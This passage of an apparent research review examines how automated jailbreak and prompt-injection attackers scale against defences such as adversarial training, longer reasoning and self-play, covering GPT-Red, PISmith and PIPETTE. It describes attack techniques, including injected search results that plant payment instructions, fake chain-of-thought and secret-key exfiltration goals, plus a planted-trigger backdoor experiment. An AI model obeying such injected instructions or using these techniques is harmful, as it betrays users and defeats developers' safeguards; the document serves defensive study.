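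*David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports a similar jump in a test where one agent tries to jailbreak another. Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate against an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B from 1.7% to 67.0%. The same attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The cleanest comparison comes from Yin and colleagues' tests of prompt injection, where every attacker started from the same small model. PAIR, which uses no training, succeeded in 16% of single attempts, while the trained PISmith succeeded in 87%, a rise of 3.6 on the logit scale. With a slope k between 1.45 and 1.73, an untrained attacker would need a capability gain of 2.1 to 2.5 to match PISmith. The gap between the weakest and strongest of the 22 attackers is 2.2. The conversion is rough because k comes from jailbreaks with up to 25 tries, but it suggests that training a small model can raise its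 success rate as much as replacing it with a model more than a hundred times its size.

But training has a narrower effect than general ability. The attackers that Padmakumar and colleagues trained improved by about 50 points on the kinds of goal they had practised and by less than 20 on others. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers trained on one target often did poorly on newer ones, although the Gemini 2.5 Flash result shows that this doesn't always happen. Attack training probably matters more than general ability when the attacker has a particular kind of goal and can practise on the target or something like it, and less when the goal is new and there are few tries.

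The target's strength also matters during training, because an attacker that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) addresses this by training the attacker on a sequence of targets, much as RL-Hammer learned from an undefended model alongside a defended one. The paper's results suggest that the sequence helps when rewards are rare. An attacker may therefore learn in stages to break a more capable target that would defeat it without training, if suitable easier targets are available. Many open models can fill that role. A developer such as OpenAI, which trained GPT-Red from one of its most capable models, can also combine training in attacks with high general ability.

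## Theory and experiments on attack spending against defence spending

An attacker can spend on more attempts or a better attacker model. A defender can spend on adversarial training, which trains the target on attacks so that it learns to resist them, or on letting the target reason for longer before it answers. When both spend more, it isn't obvious which gains.

The most general theory of this question predates modern chatbots. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined how the offense-defense balance (how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend) changes as investments grow. In their models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment helped the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels.

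### Why growth can help the attacker first and the defender later

Their cyberattack model concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each finds a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so its expected number of usable flaws is

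S = A × (N − D) / N.

The table shows what happens when N is 100 and both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds.

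Another way to measure the balance is to fix the attacker's success and calculate D/A, where A is the smallest effort that achieves it. A higher ratio means attacking is easier. An attacker who wants one usable flaw needs an effort of N/(N − D). When N is 100, this is 1.1 for D = 10, 2 for D = 50 and 10 for D = 90, so D/A rises from 9 to 25 and then falls back to 9.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. The defender can stop an attack at any point it fully protects, and with enough investment it can fully protect every point. With less investment it leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit, and the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at even one point.

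Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits its target with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose the defender fires one interceptor per missile, P is 90% and Q is 100%. Ten missiles then produce one hit, and 100 missiles produce ten. Adding missiles and interceptors in equal numbers keeps helping the attacker, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

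Attacks on models fit some of these conditions better than others. Defenders clearly leave gaps, and one dangerous answer can be enough for an attack to succeed. But training on a jailbreak usually just makes it and its close variants less likely to work, whereas a software patch removes the flaw. Developers also seem unlikely to cover every attack. In the OpenAI paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can't know the set of possible attacks in advance, and compare the situation to whack-a-mole.

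However, there may be far fewer underlying strategies than wordings. Trained attackers tend to settle on the same few tricks. If a developer's attacker model and an outsider's use similar tricks, the developer will find much of what the outsider would have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model becomes more favourable to the defender when both sides tend to find the same flaws.

The cyberattack model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest, although every new version of a language model may introduce some. It covers only one round, so neither side can respond to the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not studied this in depth.

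The theory doesn't establish which side of the peak today's models are on. A chatbot that blocks a fixed share of attacks is closer to the missile case, because more attacks get through when more are tried. A developer that can find and fix whole strategies may be closer to the software case.

### What happens when both sides double their computing

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the balance between attack and defence directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia, a family of research models, in sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

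They turned most of these models into two-label classifiers. The six tasks were to detect spam, recognise positive film reviews, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless one, check whether two passwords match, and compare the lengths of two words. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so these tests needed no judge. They also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

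All three attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. GCG was the main attack, BEAST built its string one token at a time, and the simplest attack picked tokens at random. None used an attacker model that reads the target's replies or writes a persuasive request, so the results apply to automated red teaming mainly by analogy.

In each round of adversarial training, the team attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

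To compare the two sides, they held the success rate at 2%. For each stage of training, they calculated how much computing the attacker needed to reach that rate on a single input. If D is the computing spent on adversarial training and A is the computing the attacker needs, the relationship is roughly

A = c × Dˢ,

which is a straight line with slope s when both axes are logarithmic. With s = 1, both sides can double their spending and the success rate stays at 2%. With s below 1, doubling both raises the success rate. If s is 0.5, for example, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the ratio D/A grows as D^(1 − s), so a slope below 1 means that growth favours attack.

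Every slope was below 1, and the slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

Larger models did shift the balance towards defence. Their lines lay higher and further to the left, so attacks needed more compute relative to adversarial training. This shift doesn't come only from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, because that affects both sides and would move a line diagonally, leaving the ratio of attack to defence compute unchanged. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues.

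Increasing model size without adversarial training was a much less dependable defence. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word lengths.

A slope describes how compute use grows, but it doesn't show which side uses more in total. Howe and colleagues compared the compute needed to attack one input with the compute for the defender's whole training run, which also protects every later input. An attacker with one goal could therefore use far less compute than the defender, while thousands of attackers with separate goals could together use far more.

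Earlier work on images was more discouraging. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 image classifiers to resist small pixel changes. The best accuracy under attack grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.01, so using 100 times more compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 63%. But they measured accuracy against a fixed set of attacks rather than the cost of a successful attack, so their exponent can't be compared with s.

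### What it costs to protect a larger model

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Canale used Howe and colleagues' public data to study how the resources needed for defence grow with model size when the attack stays the same. He registered his method before examining the results, which limits the room to choose whichever analysis looks best.

He defined the cost as the computing needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% and keep it there at the next test, with ordinary accuracy within two points of where it started. GCG always had 128 steps. Across eight Pythia models on the spam task, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the cost grew as

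defence cost ∝ N^0.60,

where N is now the number of parameters. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore costs about four times as much to defend. Running 128 steps of GCG against it costs about ten times as much, since each step's cost is proportional to the size of the model. On these figures, defence gets cheaper relative to a fixed number of attack steps as models grow, which supports the shift that Howe and colleagues saw.

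The computing required also fell, from about 0.3% of pretraining computing for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer training examples, although each example took more computing to process. The exponents for film reviews, passwords and word lengths were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, but the last was too uncertain to classify under Canale's rule.

There are good reasons not to extend this line to a frontier model. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their costs and made the estimated exponent too low. For the four smallest models, which shared a training schedule, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that costs rise faster at larger sizes. Canale shows mathematically that this would happen if the total cost were a sum of several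 costs growing at different rates, because the fastest-growing one would eventually make up most of the total.

The type of adversarial training mattered more than the amount. No model adversarially trained only on random strings reached the 10% target against GCG at any level of spending in the data. The lowest attack success rates for these models were between 15% and 35%.

### What extra attempts buy

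Howe and colleagues found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's computing. In their formula, the odds of success follow a power law:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κᵃ,

where ρ is the success rate and κ is the computing spent. If a were 0.5, four times the computing would double the odds. A success rate of 1% would become about 2%, a rate of 50% would become 67%, and a rate of 98% would become 99%. The attacker's return is therefore greatest, in percentage points, around the middle of the range.

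Hughes and colleagues reported a similar regularity in 2024 for Best-of-N, the attack that resubmits a request with small random changes. For k attempts, they fitted

−ln(ASR) = a × k^(−b).

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is approximately the failure rate, so the failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, k. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, it would instead fall exponentially, as (1 − p)ᵏ.

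Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference in 2025. Each goal may follow the exponential formula, but goals differ in difficulty, and after many attempts most of the remaining failures are on the hardest ones. Suppose the chance of success per attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across goals. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every goal instead had a 50% chance of success per attempt, seven attempts would bring the failure rate below 1%.

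An attacker may need few attempts to achieve any one of many goals, because some are easy, but a great many to achieve a particular difficult one. The law also depends on how many goals are nearly impossible, so a different set of requests can produce a different curve. Canale cites later work in which success grew polynomially or exponentially depending on the prompt injection.

### The price of breaking a model

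The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of the computing an attack uses, because one step of GCG can take far more than one message from PAIR. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations in each attack, including those of the target, the judge and any attacker model. They then recorded the average computing used per request by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

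The experiment compared GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates, with up to ten queries per request. Only PAIR used a generative model as the attacker, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table gives results for 200 requests from HarmBench, in trillions of operations. A dash means that the attack never succeeded on as many as half of the requests.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
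|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion), before later training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | – | – | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
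| Qwen3-4B | – | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Across the Qwen2.5 models, the compute required rose twentyfold for GCG, 2.5 times for PAIR and 2.8 times for the templates. Much of GCG's increase comes from running a target about 15 times as large, because each GCG step runs the target on 128 candidate strings. PAIR's success rate after ten queries barely changed, from 99% to 97%.

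This qualifies Howe and colleagues' more hopeful result, which came from token searches. A sensible attacker chooses the cheapest method that works. Against the largest Qwen2.5 model in the table, the templates cost about one-eighteenth as much as GCG, so making GCG more expensive would hardly affect such an attacker.

The Tulu 3 results also show that more training doesn't always protect a model better. The model was hardest to break after training on example answers. The later stages, which aimed at other qualities as well as safety, made every attack more successful. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the cost of PAIR and the templates but made GCG much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the model had trained on attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

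An average across categories can also overstate the computing needed by an attacker who is interested in only one of them. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, breaking half of the cybercrime requests with templates took about a fifth as much computing as breaking half of the harassment requests.

All of these attacks took little compute in absolute terms. A full run of PAIR against 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one GPU, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The targets were small open models without outside protections, and none of the attacks adapted to a specific defence. Well-protected systems can cost far more to break. Timm and colleagues estimated a cost of at least $14,200 per area for two frontier models, although that was for a universal jailbreak, which is harder to achieve.

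### Paying for defence with each answer

Adversarial training is mostly a one-off cost. A defender can also spend more on each answer by letting the model reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

In one task, the target had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the target answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Some attacks filled the block with many misleading examples. In others, an attacker model made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. In another task, the target answered questions using a web page that contained injected instructions.

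More reasoning by the target model generally lowered the attack success rate, often to nearly zero. In some cases a little reasoning raised it at first, perhaps because the target needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all. These results came from tasks with clear rules and unambiguous answers. On harmful requests, the attacker model often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the policy. More reasoning did not prevent this, because the target had no clear rule to apply.

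Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in 12 open models. They increased the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lower limit and 75% at the higher one. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its system message rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference to any model on harmful requests.

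The benefit of longer reasoning depends on keeping the reasoning private. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content, longer reasoning made the results worse, because every extra token is another chance to reveal something forbidden. One model went from about 90% safe to below 20% on prompt injections. Revealing a secret in the reasoning is a real leak, but mentioning an injected instruction there may be harmless, because the attacker usually wants to change the final answer or action, and a model can mention an instruction without obeying it.

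*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the benefit of longer reasoning fades when attackers can use images or gradients, which require access to the target's weights. It proposes combining longer reasoning with training that makes the model robust, such as adversarial training. Extra reasoning helped most when the model was already robust, because attacked inputs then looked more like its training data.

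A service that defends itself with longer reasoning but can't tell attacks from ordinary messages has to reason for longer about both, so a few attackers can raise the cost of all its traffic. But Zaremba and colleagues note that extra reasoning also improves ordinary answers, while many other defences make them worse. A service that already pays for long reasoning gets this protection at no extra cost.

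### Advantages that don't appear in the curves

A 2% success rate may be far too high for a system that can do serious damage, because attackers can try repeatedly. To hold an attacker with 100 separate opportunities to a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, the defender would have to reduce the success rate per opportunity to about 0.02%. Attackers can also copy a published jailbreak for almost nothing once someone else has paid for the search, and Howe and colleagues' cost for a single input doesn't account for this.

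The defender usually moves first. A developer can attack its own model before release, with access to the weights and no risk of having its account banned. If it runs the model as a service, it can later change the version that everyone uses. But if people have downloaded the model, the developer can't withdraw their copies, and they may never install a fix.

The benefit of early testing depends on whether it finds the right weakness. In another experiment, Canale planted a hidden trigger in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, so that they gave a fixed hostile reply whenever the trigger appeared. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples, but without that knowledge, general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. A planted trigger is harder to discover than most jailbreaks, but the experiment shows why a good attacker model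 can help a defender more than additional training. The hope that each stronger attacker will help to train a stronger defender depends on the attacker finding such weaknesses.

Defenders also have protections outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on what an agent may do, and the power to close accounts. Howe and colleagues left these out and suggested measuring combinations of defences in future work. Suppose, for example, that an attack gets past the model 10% of the time and a separate filter 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, so an attacker needs 200 attempts on average instead of 10.

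Now suppose that each attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + d) = 0.5% / (0.5% + 5%) ≈ 9%,

where p is the chance of success per attempt and d is the chance of losing the account. More computing doesn't help this attacker unless it improves the attacks themselves. New accounts do help, and so does practising on a copy of a similar model. In practice the model and filter will also share some blind spots, so the real success rate will be higher than 0.5%.

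Defenders also have a timing advantage, because the strongest models are closed. Attackers value open-weight models because anyone can download them, remove their safety training and run unlimited attempts in private. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap for cybersecurity.

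A developer with a leading closed model therefore has roughly three to seven months to test its systems with a more capable attacker than anyone can download, or possibly longer with an unreleased model. If attack success depends on the capability gap as Panfilov and colleagues estimate, that is a useful head start. But a product that stays in service for a year without an update will face open attackers more capable than any public model its developer could have used to test it.

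These estimates cover general ability and cybersecurity skill. The lag in skill at attacking other models could be shorter, because small open models trained to attack can do better than much larger models without that training. Some attackers won't wait for an open model, since closed models can also write jailbreaks, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did for Hagendorff and colleagues.

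## Training attackers and defenders against each other

In adversarial training, a developer usually collects attacks on a finished model, trains the model to resist them, and later repeats the process with the new version. The attacker and defender therefore each train against an outdated version of the other. In self-play, the developer trains both at the same time, so any improvement in one makes the other's task harder.

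### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. In its method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a plainly harmful request and rewrites it to look less suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

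The defender earns points for giving a harmless answer, and also for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker's score for each exchange is the defender's with the sign reversed. Some of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites those to look dangerous, so a defender that refuses everything loses points.

The paper also proves a result about a simplified version of this game. The judge gives each exchange a score r from −1 to 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower, and a plain refusal always scores 0. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Then for every prompt x,

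r(x, D(x)) ≥ 0,

where D(x) is the defender's answer. The defender could always score 0 by refusing, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If any single prompt produced a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, and the two sides wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

This guarantee is limited because the theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues accept may be hard in practice. The theorem counts any answer that the judge scores at 0 or above as "safe", including harmful answers that the judge wrongly scores that high. A defender that refuses every prompt also satisfies the theorem, so the actual training game needs extra points for answering harmless requests.

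The experiments are more useful evidence. In the first version of the paper, an attacker trained against a fixed defender gradually settled on a few patterns, while the self-play attacker's prompts were 21.8% more varied. The self-play defender was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, than a defender trained on fixed attacks. Letting both sides reason privately before they wrote increased the variety of the attacks and reduced refusals of harmless requests.

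### How GPT-Red trains

Wallace and colleagues applied self-play on a much larger scale, and mainly to prompt injection. They trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Most of the training tasks came from OpenAI's ordinary training, such as web research, coding or handling email, with one part of each task opened to the attacker. A round of training goes as follows:

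1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one defender from a group of models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually the response from a tool such as a web search, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender, revising it until it is satisfied or runs out of time. It then submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
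4. Programs and models check the final attack against the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues the task from there.
6. The program scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal and the defender on whether it resisted and completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp. The attacker controls one search result and tries to get the model to add an instruction for parents to pay their fees into the attacker's account. GPT-5.1 put the payment instruction in the PDF, while GPT-5.6 recognised it as an injection and ignored it.

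The threat model limits the attacker to one tool response or a few unimportant files. Because the program picks where the attack goes in advance, GPT-Red, unlike MUZZLE, doesn't have to search a website for a good place to put it. In some tasks, the attack must also stay within a length limit or match the tool's usual format. In the jailbreak tasks, a judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The checks reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the reply would give the user no new information. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

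Within these limits, the attacker can use a terminal to write programs that test many drafts at once. In one example, it ran five versions of a message five times each before choosing one. In another, it found a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with each query.

The PIN example shows why a sequence of queries can achieve more than the same number of independent attempts. A blind guess at a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. An attacker that can get the defender to reveal which half of a range contains the PIN needs at most 14 answers, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. When Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches, they used an attacker with fixed weights and no special training, so the advantage of sequential queries came only from feedback during the run. Training adds to this advantage. In a separate test on indirect injections, GPT-Red succeeded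 more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

### What self-play changes, and why one defender isn't enough

To study the training itself, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on tasks like the PIN example. The attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker first made crude attempts to override the system message. Later it began using what the paper calls fake chain-of-thought, text that imitates the defender's private reasoning. The defender can then treat an outside instruction as a conclusion it has already reached.

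Defenders trained this way improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against an attacker with fixed weights, even when that attacker could query the defender. This is the paper's best evidence for self-play because it compares kinds of attacker under otherwise similar conditions. But the comparison covers only direct injections and a smaller GPT-5 model.

Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker had learned more than the quirks of its latest opponent. The researchers also trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn. They report, without showing the data, that this attacker did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to end up repeating one kind of attack.

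Self-play with a single defender often collapsed too. Adding defenders can help. Suppose trick A works on one defender 90% of the time and trick B never does, while the reverse is true for a second defender. An attacker that trains only against the first succeeds 90% of the time by always using A, and learning B wouldn't improve that rate. If it trains against both equally often, always using A succeeds only 45% of the time. To get back to 90%, it has to learn both tricks and test which one works on each defender.

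Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then replayed each successful attack against the other eight. Many of the attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted them to particular defenders. The failures don't show how many distinct strategies the attacker had learned, since one strategy can need different wording for different models.

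### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used the finished model to generate a large set of prompt injections, which it included in GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 learned from these attacks in a more traditional way and did not itself take part in the self-play. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red.

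The table shows the share of attacks that the models resisted. The older search and function-calling test comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and its figure is for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model.

| Test | Source of the attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought | An attacker that specialised in this trick | 5.2% | 95.9% |
| Replayed injection contest | GPT-Red, attacking live | – | over 96% |
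| Strong attacks and whole datasets held out of training | GPT-Red | – | over 50%, up to 89% |
| Older search and function-calling test | A fixed set of known attacks | 42.3% | 91.0% |
| Injection contest from 2025 | People | – | 100% |

The improvement on fake chain-of-thought is the most striking result, but GPT-5.1's low score is unsurprising because the attacker specialized in a technique that GPT-5.1 had not been trained to resist. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to GPT-Red's attacks.

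The held-out tests were harder. For one, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. On the worst of these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% of the attacks.

In the replayed contest, GPT-Red attacked each model in the same kinds of scenario that people had faced in a 2025 competition. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 averaged below 4% per attempt, but an attacker who kept trying would be more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

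OpenAI's announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, this kind of average divides successful attacks by total queries to the defender. The denominator therefore seems to include the attacker's trial runs, which would make the rate lower than one based only on finished attacks.

A model can also resist injections by doing less of what the user asks. GPT-Red's training discourages this by withholding the reward from a defender that abandons the user's task. OpenAI designed tests for unnecessary refusals and says that ordinary abilities were unaffected, but it gives no figures for either. GPT-5.6 Sol did improve on other tests. For example, it scored 60.5 on a set of professional health questions, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5. But improvements from other training can hide a loss caused by injection training. Training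 the same model with and without GPT-Red's attacks would show whether there was such a loss.

### When one attacker supplies both the training and the test

GPT-Red generated the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, and it also ran or supplied much of the test. If GPT-Red never finds a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 won't train on it and most of the tests won't include it.

Suppose ten strategies work against a target model, and the attacker can use only six of them. Training the target on those attacks stops all six from working. In a test with the same attacker, the success rate falls to zero, while an outsider who picks one of the original ten at random still has a 40% chance of picking one that works. In practice, learning to ignore one kind of injection often helps against others, but this test can't measure how much.

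Another problem with the replayed contest is that GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, including the older models in the comparison, but not against GPT-5.6. Some of the drop in its success rate may come from the target being unfamiliar. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the test, which reduces this disadvantage, but a tougher test would also let it train against GPT-5.6 first.

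Testing on held-out datasets and on coding, which was held out entirely, shows that GPT-5.6 can resist GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings, but not that it can resist an unfamiliar attacker.

Three results largely avoid the circularity. After a person corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 was found to have resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 contest. It also did better than GPT-5.1 on TensorTrust, a public collection of injections that people wrote while playing an online game. Resistance rose from 42.3% to 91.0% on the older search and function-calling test, which uses a fixed set of known attacks. The improvement is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of testing with GPT-Red.

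But all three independent tests use saved attacks, which can't adapt to GPT-5.6. The live contest is adaptive but not independent. The evidence is therefore weakest for an adaptive attacker that uses different strategies from GPT-Red, which is the kind of attacker a developer should worry about most.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested it with adaptive, multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI considers this test provisional, but it showed no improvement like the one for prompt injection. As with the attackers that Padmakumar and colleagues trained, most of the benefit seems to be in cases similar to those the models practised.

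### More attacks, or more kinds of attack

Results in He and colleagues' paper on PIPETTE suggest that the attacker that succeeds most often is not always the best choice for adversarial training.

They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from the AgentDyn benchmark. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33.39%. They then trained copies of Qwen3-4B on each method's attacks and tested them on 40 different tasks from AgentDojo.

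He and colleagues trained the defenders in two ways. In imitation training, the defender learned to take the same actions as an undefended model that had not seen the injection. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They repeated both with Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested each defender against three new attacks: a fixed one that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat, a search that evolves a grid of candidates, and TAP. The table shows how often the most successful of the three hijacked each defender. PIPETTE-Red is their own attacker.

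| Defender and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | On PISmith's | On PIPETTE-Red's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The first row is the paper's main example of a larger collection producing a weaker defender. The difference between 27.5% and 47.5% is eight of the 40 tasks. In the other three rows, RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks, and one of those differences favours PISmith. The Llama rows are also a weak test of quantity, because the two attackers found almost equal numbers of attacks on that model (1,671 and 1,783). The results show that counting successes is an unreliable way to choose training data, but they don't show that PISmith's attacks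 are generally worse.

To save computing, He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against an undefended Qwen3-4B, ten from each of AgentDojo's four settings. They call this a stress test, so the percentages don't estimate how often the defenders would fail across the whole benchmark.

In PIPETTE-Red, a language model rates how fully a list of known techniques explains a successful attack, and the attack earns a larger novelty reward when the list explains less of it. The list has 32 techniques, such as pretending that the user's task is finished and announcing a new one, or presenting the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list. Replacing an account number or rewording a sentence earns almost nothing, because the known techniques still explain the attack. An algorithm rebuilds the list every 25 training steps and keeps earlier techniques on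 it, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by reusing an old technique.

Defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks did best in all four rows. But PIPETTE-Red found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the results don't show whether the variety of its attacks or their number made the difference. Training defenders on equal numbers of attacks from each source would be a fairer comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the collections differ in size and that they haven't shown that limited variety is the only cause of the differences between defenders. Nobody has compared the novelty-rating model's scores with human judgments.

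Their results without attacks show why the missing figures for GPT-5.6 matter. The original Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of AgentDojo's user tasks. It completed 15.46% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 29.90% after reinforcement learning on the same attacks. Rewarding the defender for completing the user's task wasn't enough to prevent this decline. The reward depended only on whether the whole run succeeded, so a defender that ignored the injection but abandoned the task scored zero, as did one that obeyed the attacker.

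PIPETTE's own training method gives the defender more specific feedback. It teaches the defender to check whether the last tool response contains an instruction, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. It also scores each token y that the defender writes:

score = log [ P(y | told to ignore the injection) / P(y | told to obey it) ].

A token gets a positive score if the model would be more likely to write it after a warning to ignore the injection, and a negative score if the model would be more likely to write it after an order to obey the injection. The warning and the order are used only during training. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.24% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before, and Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 61.86% to 64.95%.

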